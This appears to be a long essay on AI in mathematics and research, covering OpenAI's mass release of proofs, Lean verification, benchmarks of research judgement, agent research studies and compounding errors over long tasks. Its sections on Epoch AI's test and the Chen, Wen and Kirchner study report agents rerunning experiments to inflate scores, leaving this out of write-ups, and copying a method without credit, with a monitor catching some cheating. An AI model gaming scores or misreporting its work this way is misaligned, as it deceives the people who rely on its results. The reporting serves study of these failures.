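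OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts. According to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) ("OpenAI withdraws three mathematics papers over a sign error; Terence Tao reposts call to 'stop working with OpenAI'"), the revisions repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and dependencies, and updated one out-of-date citation. A company spokesperson described an iterative process in which OpenAI fixes the errors it can and withdraws the papers it can't fix.

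### Why three withdrawals tell us little about the error rate

On 10 October the count was still three withdrawals and fourteen repairs. That is 0.4% of the manuscripts withdrawn and 2.4% either withdrawn or repaired, which would be a very good record for a human journal. Both figures are lower bounds on the errors, because a paper is corrected only after someone reads it closely enough to find the fault, and four days is little time for that. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the flaw in it eleven years later.

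What we'd need to know is how many of the papers somebody had read with that kind of care. The three withdrawals count as one independent error. If specialists had carefully read 36 of the 216 or so results without a Lean proof and found that one error, we should expect about six fatal errors among the 216. If they had read all but a few, there would be hardly any left to find. If they had read only ten, the estimate would be more than twenty. (One error is a terrible basis for any of these estimates, but that is all the early record provides.)

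Readers also start with the famous problems and the fields where they can judge the work quickly, so a mistake in a long paper on an obscure question could go unnoticed for years. It would do little harm until a person, or perhaps another AI system, built on the result.

Specialists found that almost half the submissions to First Proof's October round fell short. The failure rate should be much lower for OpenAI's manuscripts, because OpenAI published results on only 9% of the problems it tried, but nobody has yet read them as thoroughly. At the June round's ratio of about 30 specialists to 39 proofs, reviewing all 722 manuscripts would take about 550 specialists, and one manuscript is 199 pages long.

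### What Lean settles

A proof in Lean is code that derives a statement from basic axioms and results that Lean has already accepted. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks each step. The result doesn't depend on how the proof was found, how long it is or how persuasive it sounds. If the proof contains an unjustified step, such as the "standard arguments" that First Proof's referees kept finding, Lean rejects it. For a given formal statement, Lean's false acceptance rate is as low as that of any checker in this field.

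Human referees can't match that on long proofs. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. A panel of referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then organised a formal proof to remove the remaining doubt, using proof assistants older than Lean. He and a large team finished it in 2014, after more than a decade of work.

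That effort kept exact checking out of ordinary mathematics, but it has now dropped sharply. Language models can do much of the translation from ordinary proofs into formal code, called autoformalisation. By November, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* carried an item on how this ability is changing mathematics. OpenAI released about 156 Lean proofs with the results and promised to add more, so the 42% could rise without anyone proving anything new.

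We can't treat the results with Lean proofs as a random sample of the release. A result is easier to formalise if its proof is short or its area of mathematics already has a good formal library, and some areas have almost no library at all. Formalising a result may also expose an error, and the result would then presumably never appear in the collection. The results without Lean proofs may therefore be more likely to contain errors than the formalised ones were before translation.

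### What a person still has to read

Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement means what a mathematician intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that the gap between one prime and the next is always smaller than some bound. The gap after 7 is 11 − 7, or 4. If the formal statement subtracts the primes in the wrong order, it uses 7 − 11, which Lean defines as 0 for natural numbers. Every "gap" is then 0, so the statement holds for any positive bound, and Lean will accept a one-line proof of it.

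Such slips matter more when the search is powerful, for the same reason that flaws in Eurisko's war game did. Suppose someone translates 4,000 open problems into Lean and makes 1% of them trivially true by mistake. A good system will solve all 40 of those. If it also solves 160 correctly translated problems, a fifth of its machine-checked successes are worthless. Starting from an ordinary proof and formalising it afterwards reduces the danger, because people should be suspicious if a 50-page argument shrinks to one line of code.

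Checking a statement is still far less work than checking a proof. In August, OpenAI released ten results, each with a formal proof. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), someone who trusts Lean has to examine twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages to check them. The saving can be much larger. In the October release, a 199-page paper on the Riemann zeta function has a formal statement of nine lines.

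The zeros of the zeta function determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros still in question lie in a vertical strip, and if the Riemann hypothesis is true, they all lie on its centre line. The model proved that none have a real part above 7/8, which by symmetry rules out a quarter of the strip. The formal statement of this result uses the definition of the zeta function in Mathlib, the shared library that Lean users have built and used for years. That leaves little room for a hidden mistake, and someone outside the company has already repeated the check.

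A short statement is reassuring only if its definitions can be trusted. The zeta function is a good case because many people had already used its definition for other purposes. Work on newer or more exotic objects often needs definitions that the library doesn't contain. The person or model doing the formalisation has to write them, and an error in one changes the meaning of every theorem that uses it. A reader also has to check that the proof doesn't assume the hard part as an extra axiom, though Lean can quickly list the axioms behind any result.

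According to Leech and colleagues, as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements across the release match the original problems. Checking this is a much smaller job than refereeing 722 papers, and specialists can divide it among themselves, but it still requires someone who knows the problem well and can read Lean.

Checking a proof in Lean does not show whether the result is worth having. *OpenAI Math Collection* lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which sets limits on how closely any fast method can approximate the best answers to a whole class of optimisation problems. It also lists a paper on "Snaky", a shape of six squares that one player tries to complete in a relative of noughts and crosses. People know that the Unique Games Conjecture matters more because they have spent more than twenty years finding out what else would follow from it.

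### The dispute over proofs and understanding

In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read it, explain it to each other, find simpler versions, generalise it and use it elsewhere, not because they check each line. This process tends to expose false theorems. The essay cites an estimate that mathematicians were publishing 200,000 theorems a year, most of which everyone ignored. Human attention was already the scarce resource, and DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis doubted that anyone would give long machine-readable proofs any attention.

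The argument is now weaker as an account of how we find out whether a theorem is true, because a machine can check any proof that someone manages to formalise, even one that is unpleasant to read. It still looks right about what mathematicians do with a theorem afterwards. A Lean certificate doesn't explain, simplify or generalise a proof, and mathematicians do this work to turn the proof into something other people can use.

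Many mathematicians objected to the release. On 7 October, a group of professional mathematicians, whose name in Chinese translates as the Human Mathematics Association, declared that nobody in the field had asked for this work and that releasing more than 700 documents at once was a show of power rather than of scholarship. According to 金融界, the group urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and return to a science centred on human understanding, and Terence Tao reposted the declaration. Tao had warned in March about theories arriving faster than scientists can judge them, and the release was a fair example.

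More than two dozen Fields medallists had earlier signed an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. According to TechSpot's summary, the letter warned that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematical research. An advisory group of leading mathematicians, which OpenAI had recently helped to assemble, asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. OpenAI followed the group's advice on how to publish but rejected this request, saying it needs such tests to develop tools for scientists. It has promised to improve its exposition and citations and to fund workshops on understanding the major results.

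Part of the objection is that solving problems isn't the same as creating concepts. Mathematicians often value a hard problem mainly for the ideas people invent while trying to solve it. Much of modern number theory grew out of attempts to prove Fermat's last theorem, which has almost no uses itself. If a machine supplies an answer without a new way of thinking, the field may not get the ideas that made the problem worth working on.

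The fact can still be extraordinary. Whatever they lack, AI systems can now solve problems that generations of specialists had failed to solve. Besides Navier–Stokes and the Unique Games Conjecture, AI produced the first zero-free strip for the zeta function, which the mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal". A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of AI, followed in November. The Unique Games and zero-free strip proofs both have Lean versions.

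The novelty of the ideas is harder to judge. The paper on the zero-free strip introduces a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers remain after removing unwanted ones, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Leech and colleagues quote one commentator who rated its originality as "nothing much". The number theorist Frank Calegari called the result "a very strong intermediate result" of a kind that nobody had expected anyone to prove without proving the whole hypothesis. Combining existing methods in this way is what Boden calls combinational creativity, and it was enough for a result that had eluded everyone else. So the critics may be right that the model creates few new concepts, but they would be wrong to infer that such a model can't go very far.

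Like First Proof, the release can't test Wolf's complaint that AI doesn't ask the right questions, because people had posed the problems, often decades earlier, and decided that the answers would matter.

### When the checker is exact

When a correct formal statement is available, checking the final proof is no longer the bottleneck. A thousand plausible failed proofs use computing time, but they never reach the reader.

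The model left more than 3,600 problems without a published result, and a better final check would have solved few of them. It could have helped only if OpenAI had been discarding correct proofs, or holding them back because nobody was sure of them. For the other problems, the model never produced a complete proof to check. On this evidence, the system was limited by its ability to generate proofs, as the ideas camp would predict.

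Finding a long proof also takes judgement along the way. An agent working for three hours has to decide which lemma to attempt, when to abandon an approach and which half-finished idea to keep working on. Lean can check the proof of a lemma, but not whether the lemma will lead anywhere. A run might fail because the agent never had the decisive idea, which is a failure of generation, or because it had the idea early and dropped it for something that looked more promising, which is a failure of judgement. The lack of a proof doesn't show which of these happened.

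OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results, all of them successes. Summaries of a few dozen failures on problems that someone later solved would be more useful here, because specialists could check whether the model had abandoned the idea that worked or had never come up with it.

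## Choosing research ideas and carrying them out

Mathematicians had already posed the problems that OpenAI's model attempted, and a correct proof settles each one for good. Most research has neither advantage. Someone developing a new way to train language models has to guess which of several ideas might work, spend weeks building one, and then decide from noisy experiments whether it worked. *Research judgement*, often called taste, is the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing before doing the work. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question that scientific agents raise for policymakers and funders.

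### Ratings before and after the experiments

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) reports the first large blind comparison between research ideas from experts and from a language model. The ideas were about natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Forty-nine researchers wrote ideas, and 79, including some of the writers, reviewed ideas without knowing which came from the model. On a ten-point scale, the reviewers rated the model's ideas more novel on average than the experts' (5.64 against 4.84), but slightly less feasible.

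But nobody had tried any of the ideas. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 experts and randomly assigned each an idea from a person or the model. Each expert spent more than 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a four-page paper on the results, which other experts reviewed blind. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research projects develop, lists how the average ratings changed between the written idea and the finished project.

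| Rating | Change for the model's ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the experiments, reviewers expected the model's ideas to be more effective than the human ideas, scoring them 6.00 against 4.83. Afterwards the model's ideas scored lower, at 4.13 against 4.78, but that difference is small enough to be luck, so it is unclear whether they were actually worse. Reviewers of a written idea often had to speculate about whether it would work, while reviewers of a finished project could look at the results. Si and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that the scores fell because people changed the model's ideas while carrying them out.

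The way the model's ideas were selected may explain part of the fall. The model wrote thousands of ideas, and an automatic ranker picked the ones to be reviewed through a tournament of pairwise comparisons. Any imperfect judge that picks from a large pool will favour ideas that look better than they are. Suppose half the variation in ratings comes from how good the ideas are and half from how well they read. An idea rated four points above average will then be, on average, only two points better than average. If the human reviewers were swayed by the same kind of writing that raised an idea's rank in the tournament, their ratings would have been too high for the same reason.

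Experts overrated the model's ideas by a wide margin when they had only a description. This is evidence that people also find it hard to judge untried ideas, and it affects how much we can trust every other study that uses expert ratings as the standard.

### Many ideas, few of them different

In the 2024 study, the model wrote 4,000 short ideas on each topic, and about 200 remained after Si, Yang and Hashimoto removed near-duplicates. By the first section's formula, losing 95% of the ideas reduces the gain from picking the best one by only a quarter. A perfect judge gains about 3.6 standard deviations by picking the best of 4,000 independent ideas and about 2.7 by picking the best of 200. But the remaining 200 may also cover a small part of the topic, which would make them more alike in quality, and asking for another 4,000 would mostly produce the same ideas again.

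Switching to a different model may not produce very different research ideas. In 2025 Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models, 50 times each, for a metaphor about time. Most of the answers were versions of "time is a river", and a smaller group compared time to a weaver. The study tested metaphors rather than research plans, but developers train most models on much the same text, so the models' research ideas could well overlap for the same reason.

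*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested six models on proposing research. The models received the literature of four research areas up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The benchmark compares these with what people in those areas published in 2026. Taken together, the proposals could cite as wide a range of work as the human papers, and they took up the same tasks and methods, but they rarely contained the concrete approaches that people went on to pursue. A better filter would have had plenty of proposals to choose from, but few with those approaches, so this looks like a failure of generation.

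The proposals that resembled no human paper got the worst ratings in blind expert reviews, which suggests that the models had not found good directions that everyone else had missed. The models' proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. This comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, since people mostly publish the ideas that worked. It also relies on ratings of untried ideas, which the 2025 experiment gave us reason to doubt. A proposal as strange as Copernicus's would probably also have matched no human paper and received poor ratings.

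### Choosing between two proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests models' ability to judge research ideas separately from their ability to generate them. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 AI safety research proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal, discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. A model reads both proposals and predicts which one the researcher preferred.

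Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 models, was right 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree with 77% of the preferences. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, though they were among the leading models on general tests of agents.

The models' scores are roughly what we'd expect if they had all guessed, so the ranking is weak evidence of which models are better. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the 92 pairs would get 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. Out of 19 people tossing coins, the luckiest would score about 60% and the unluckiest about 40%. The best evidence that Fable 5 did more than guess is that its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on each pair, and rose by the same amount in a harder version where it saw only one proposal at a time.

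Each proposal answered a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. The researchers and the models had instructions to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often judged by this anyway, which caused some of their errors. In 18 of the pairs, both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 other pairs, so its total of 60% means it was right on only about a quarter of these 18. Guessing is unlikely to produce a score that low, which suggests that the model consistently preferred the wrong thing. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

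Swapping the order of two proposals also changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Research summarised in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found that language models' reviews of papers focus on technical validity and give novelty less weight than expert reviews do. The Amsterdam students who chose the "best" ideas similarly leaned towards feasible ones.

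### What agreement with experts can show

Before any discussion, the researchers' own preferences agreed 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Keeping only strongly confident preferences after discussion raised agreement to 68%, and requiring a gap of two points raised it further. The researchers had about six minutes to read each proposal and four to discuss it. In 17% of the disagreements somebody had misread the text, and in 23% the researchers had different expectations, such as how well a technique would work. One person supplied about 40% of the final preferences.

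We can estimate how much this noise hurts a good judge. Suppose every researcher picks the better proposal with probability q, and their mistakes are independent. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.77$$

which gives a q of about 0.87. A perfect judge would then score only 87% on TASTE, and a model that scored 60% would really be right about 64% of the time. So noise of this kind hides little of the models' ability. The assumption of independence is generous to the researchers, though, because people in a small field may share a fashion, and a shared fashion raises agreement without making anyone right.

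A score on pairs can also be turned into the correlation ρ from the first section. If the judge's scores and the true quality are jointly normal, the judge puts a random pair in the right order with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

A judge that is right 60% of the time has a ρ of about 0.31, and one that is right 77% of the time has a ρ of about 0.75. Using the first judge to pick the best of 100 proposals would gain 0.8 standard deviations, and using the second would gain 1.9. These figures are too high for ordinary use, because TASTE leaves out close comparisons. But they show why a judge only slightly better than chance can still be worth using when ideas are easy to generate, and how much a human-level judge would add.

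"Quality" here means what the researchers preferred. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the researchers could have been right about which proposal would lead to better research. TASTE can show that a model would be a poor substitute for these ten researchers.

Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals for each question, and an automatic selection process with access to proposals by full-time researchers helped narrow them to three. Only 14% of the scores given to the selected proposals were 4 or 5, where 4 meant a junior researcher's idea on a good day. Either good proposals were rare among the 80 or the selection process missed them.

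### Two research questions without a score

A good first idea is only the start of a project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and asked the papers' authors to review the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when new tabular data no longer resembles the data a model is suited to. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model and further credit for computing.

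They chose this method partly because ordinary peer review is unreliable. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Authors who have spent months on a question should be harder to fool, but these authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach.

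The authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with no help except some fixes to the surrounding software. Their hypotheses were similar to the authors' first ideas, but they abandoned them after tests on small or artificial data sets. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other rejected its hypotheses one after another and wrote a paper concluding that nothing of the kind could work, which one author called "a huge leap". Both agents had started with their most ambitious idea, so each hasty rejection left them with a weaker one. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

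The agents could request reviews from a second copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper. In about fifteen rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the authors later found, such as that the agent had hand-picked the personality traits it studied. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims in response, but never replaced the data or the basic design. When one outside reviewing tool gave a more favorable review than the others, both agents gave its verdict too much weight.

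This system seems able to recognise a bad paper but not to write a good one, and Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such a reviewer could help train better agents. But they point out that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. Even an accurate rejection doesn't show which of twenty listed faults is fatal, and the agents treated the worst faults as no more urgent than the minor ones. In Li's arithmetic tests, noticing an error and repairing it were also separate skills.

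According to the team's essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had locked themselves into an approach and couldn't use the feedback. I would be surprised if two projects could settle the question.

 A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in nearly all the same ways.

### A score, but no known answer

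*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one on measured performance. For comparison, Epoch AI used SDPO, a recently published method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each could use 3,000 hours of GPU time.

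Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and at equal running times it achieved only 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods the model had access to.

Both models also reran nearly identical experiments so that random variation would make their methods look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol left them out of its write-up. Both write-ups described at length new mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Because the models inflated their scores deliberately, being better at spotting the problem wouldn't have been enough to prevent it.

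Noise of this kind can lead a researcher to keep a worthless change or drop a good one. Suppose results vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 points. If a researcher runs a worthless change ten times and keeps the best result, the change will look about 4.6 points better than it is. If a change really improves the score by 2 points, but the researcher compares a single run of it with a single run of the old method and drops it unless it wins, they will drop it about 32% of the time. With ten runs of each, that falls to about 7%. Epoch's agents made the first mistake, and the agents in the Kirgis study made something like the second.

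Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 had the right idea and tried to implement SDPO, but gave up after several negative experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks.

### Beating the experts' ideas

Two months earlier, agents had done much better on a different set of problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to fix ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score based on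 three to five benchmarks. The agents could read each other's results and build on them.

The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the faults. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the researchers closed 20%.

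Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them. The agents also tried roughly 150 methods for each fault, compared with about four human ideas. If all these ideas had been equally likely to come out best, the agents would have won on any one fault 97% of the time and on all seven about 83% of the time. Their winning on all seven is therefore compatible with their ideas being no better on average than the researchers'. The agents' advantage was that they could easily test many ideas and find out which ones worked.

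In a further experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, which also suggests that the quality of the first idea matters much less when agents can test and revise as they go.

The agents' ideas weren't very varied either. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a well-known paper. On power seeking, 95% used the same family of training methods. As the runs went on, variety stayed flat or declined slightly while the scores kept rising.

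Some agents gamed the score here too. A monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, and 26 of these were reruns in the hope of a lucky result. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating, partly because the final tests used material that the agents couldn't see.

### Does the score explain the difference?

These studies only partly support the case for the checker. Agents with a score beat experts' ideas, and agents without one wrote papers that experts rejected, but Epoch's agents also had a score.

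| Study | Score during the work | What the task needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues | No, only AI reviews | An original paper | Two rejections |
| Owen and Bye | Yes | A new method | At most 15% of the human gain at equal running time |
| Chen, Wen and Kirchner | Yes | Any method that works | Beat the best human idea on all seven faults |

The tasks differed in how much originality they required, and the agents did well only where a variation on published methods was enough. Prime Intellect, an AI company, saw the same limit when it had agents reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. Progress was easy to measure, but no run produced a fundamentally new method. Fable 5 and Opus 5 still did far better than the other models. They differed from the others in which experiments they chose, how careful they were and how they interpreted noisy results.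 These are largely differences in judgement, so judgement mattered even though the agents had a score to guide them and produced no original ideas.

The human standard also differed between studies. Epoch compared its agents with a finished, published method, while Chen, Wen and Kirchner compared theirs with untested proposals. Agents that beat a researcher's first idea could easily lose to the method the same researcher would develop over three months of experiments.

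A score also depends on a good deal of human judgement. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose the ten faults and inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each benchmark before using it. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) warns that even a discovery made with a generic prompt can hide the expertise that people put into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the answer. Agents seem to struggle when they have to supply more of this judgement themselves. In the benchmark of 25 machine-learning problems described in Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), agents had to design their own experiments and measures of success, and all five models fell below the target.

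Isolating the checker's effect would require changing the score while keeping the task the same. For example, the agents could work on sycophancy again with every benchmark result hidden until the end. Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran a small experiment that instead kept the score and demanded more originality. Two extra agents could use a method only if a language model judged it novel enough. The winning methods' novelty ratings rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The new ratings were well above those of the human ideas, and the methods did as well as before or better on the benchmarks. In separate simulated conversations, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

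## Long tasks: whether errors pile up or get repaired

The agents in the research projects above worked for up to six days. Most of an agent's many steps depend on earlier ones, so a small mistake on the first day could ruin the work that follows unless the agent finds it in time.

### The compounding-error argument

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argued in 2023 that this problem dooms language models that write one token at a time. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the run. The chance of getting through n steps is then

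$$(1-e)^n$$

If the chance of an error at each step, e, is 1%, a run of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time, and a run of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun thought only a major redesign could fix this.

If the system catches and fixes 90% of its errors as soon as it makes them, only 0.1% of steps leave an error behind, and the chance of finishing 100 steps correctly rises to about 90%. At 1,000 steps it is back to 37%. The system can therefore handle tasks ten times as long with the same success rate, but that rate still falls towards zero as tasks get longer.

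Going back over earlier work can stop the fall. *Faith and Fate* (2023), which other researchers cite as a formal proof of LeCun's argument, contains a formula that allows for recovery. Let s_n be the chance that the work is right after n steps, and c the chance that a step puts right any work that has already gone wrong. Then

$$s_n = (1-e)\,s_{n-1} + c\,(1-s_{n-1})$$

and s_n settles at c/(c + e), however long the run. In *Faith and Fate*, c is the most that luck could contribute, as when a second mistake happens to cancel the first. If that chance is tiny, long-run success is close to zero. An agent that keeps testing its work could have a much larger c. The table uses an error rate of 1% throughout.

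| Steps | No repair | 90% of errors fixed at once, the rest never | Each later step has a 10% chance of repairing the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 94% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 91% |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | 0.005% | 91% |

The system in the last column is much worse at catching a fresh error, but it keeps checking for errors it missed. This works only if old errors stay visible and can still be undone. For example, a failing software test keeps failing until somebody fixes the program, but an email can't be unsent once the error is found.

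### Which assumptions fail

Error rates vary between steps. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that grammar and context largely settle most tokens, and that errors concentrate in a few key ones. Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens has 20 key tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and the other 980 each have a 0.001% chance. The whole text is then right about 81% of the time. This explains how models can write several coherent pages, but long tasks will still fail if they bring proportionally more key decisions. With 2,000 key tokens and no repair, success is again almost impossible.

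Errors aren't independent either, but the chance of a flawless run doesn't depend on what happens after the first error. If 1% of all steps are wrong but the errors come in bursts of ten, about 90% of 100-step runs contain no error, compared with 37% if the errors are scattered. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) says that if one error makes the next more likely, the real success rate can only be lower than the formula predicts, which doesn't follow. Bursts do harm by lowering c, because an agent that has just made a mistake is badly placed to notice it.

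Some theories of compounding errors assume the decline in accuracy. *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (2025) supposes that the chance of an error rises towards certainty as reasoning gets longer, and says the exact curve was chosen for convenience. It then concludes that success becomes exponentially less likely as reasoning gets longer, which is unsurprising given that assumption.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

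Engineers faced this problem in the first computers, which contained thousands of vacuum tubes that could fail at any time. In lectures published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann proved that a machine built from unreliable parts can be reliable if the parts' error rate is below a certain threshold.

The simplest version of his method does every operation three times and takes the majority result. If each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is wrong when two or three copies are, which has probability

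$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

An error rate of 10% becomes 2.8%, and one of 1% becomes about 0.03%. With a vote at every step, the 100-step run would succeed 97% of the time instead of 37%.

That assumes a perfect vote counter, but the counter is also made of unreliable parts. Suppose it gives the wrong result with probability ε. If the three signals coming in are each wrong with probability η, the signal going out is wrong with probability

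$$\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3)$$

If each part errs 1% of the time, repeated voting holds the signal's error rate at about 1.03%, so errors don't pile up. If parts err more than one time in six, each round of voting adds more error than it removes, and the signal decays until it is no better than a coin toss. A machine that also has to compute something needs parts with an error rate well below one in six. To get the final error rate below that of a single part, von Neumann carried each signal on a bundle of wires and took the majority as the answer. With enough wires, the chance of a wrong answer can be as small as the designer likes.

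Voting can't correct errors that all the copies share. Suppose each copy is wrong 1% of the time, and half of those errors are shared by all the copies. The vote is then wrong at least 0.5% of the time, and the 100-step run succeeds only about 60% of the time. Thirty copies would do barely better than three. Copies of one language model have the same training and often make the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence of a correct answer than agreement among three vacuum tubes.

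In *Increasingly bizarre typos?*, Geoffrey Irving applies the threshold to thought. He thinks people fall short of it because evolution gave them error correction in some areas and far too little in others.

The analogy is good for thoughts that end in something definite, such as a sum or a line of a formal proof. It is much weaker elsewhere. Each wire in von Neumann's machine carries a 0 or a 1, so the counter can detect an error just by comparing the wire with two others. Three essays on whether a theory is promising will all differ, and comparing them doesn't show which is wrong. Irving's conclusion therefore holds only where errors are easy to recognise. He thinks the worst human errors, such as the failure to deal with climate change, persist because corrections that scientists already have don't spread to the people who need them. The research agents had a similar problem when a reviewer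 listed their papers' worst faults and they responded by adding caveats.

### How long a task agents can finish

The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It gives agents software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and estimates how long a skilled person would need for each. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length, in human working time, at which it is expected to succeed half the time. The agent usually works several times faster than the person would.

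| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a work week | |

The first four rows are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). It used 228 tasks and found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. The Opus 4.6 estimate is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. Weeks earlier, she had guessed that the best model would reach a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year.

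By then METR was running out of hard tasks. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. In March, METR (2026) also found a mistake in its analysis, and correcting it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. The models did much worse when the work called for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports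 that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The length of tasks these systems can complete rose from a few minutes to a work week in under four years, which refutes the idea that compounding errors limit them to short tasks. LeCun's formula can still be right, but only if training and better tools can shrink the error rate e several hundredfold.

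A long task also requires keeping track of earlier work, not just working for many hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that 1,000 separate one-hour problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do them at the same time. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

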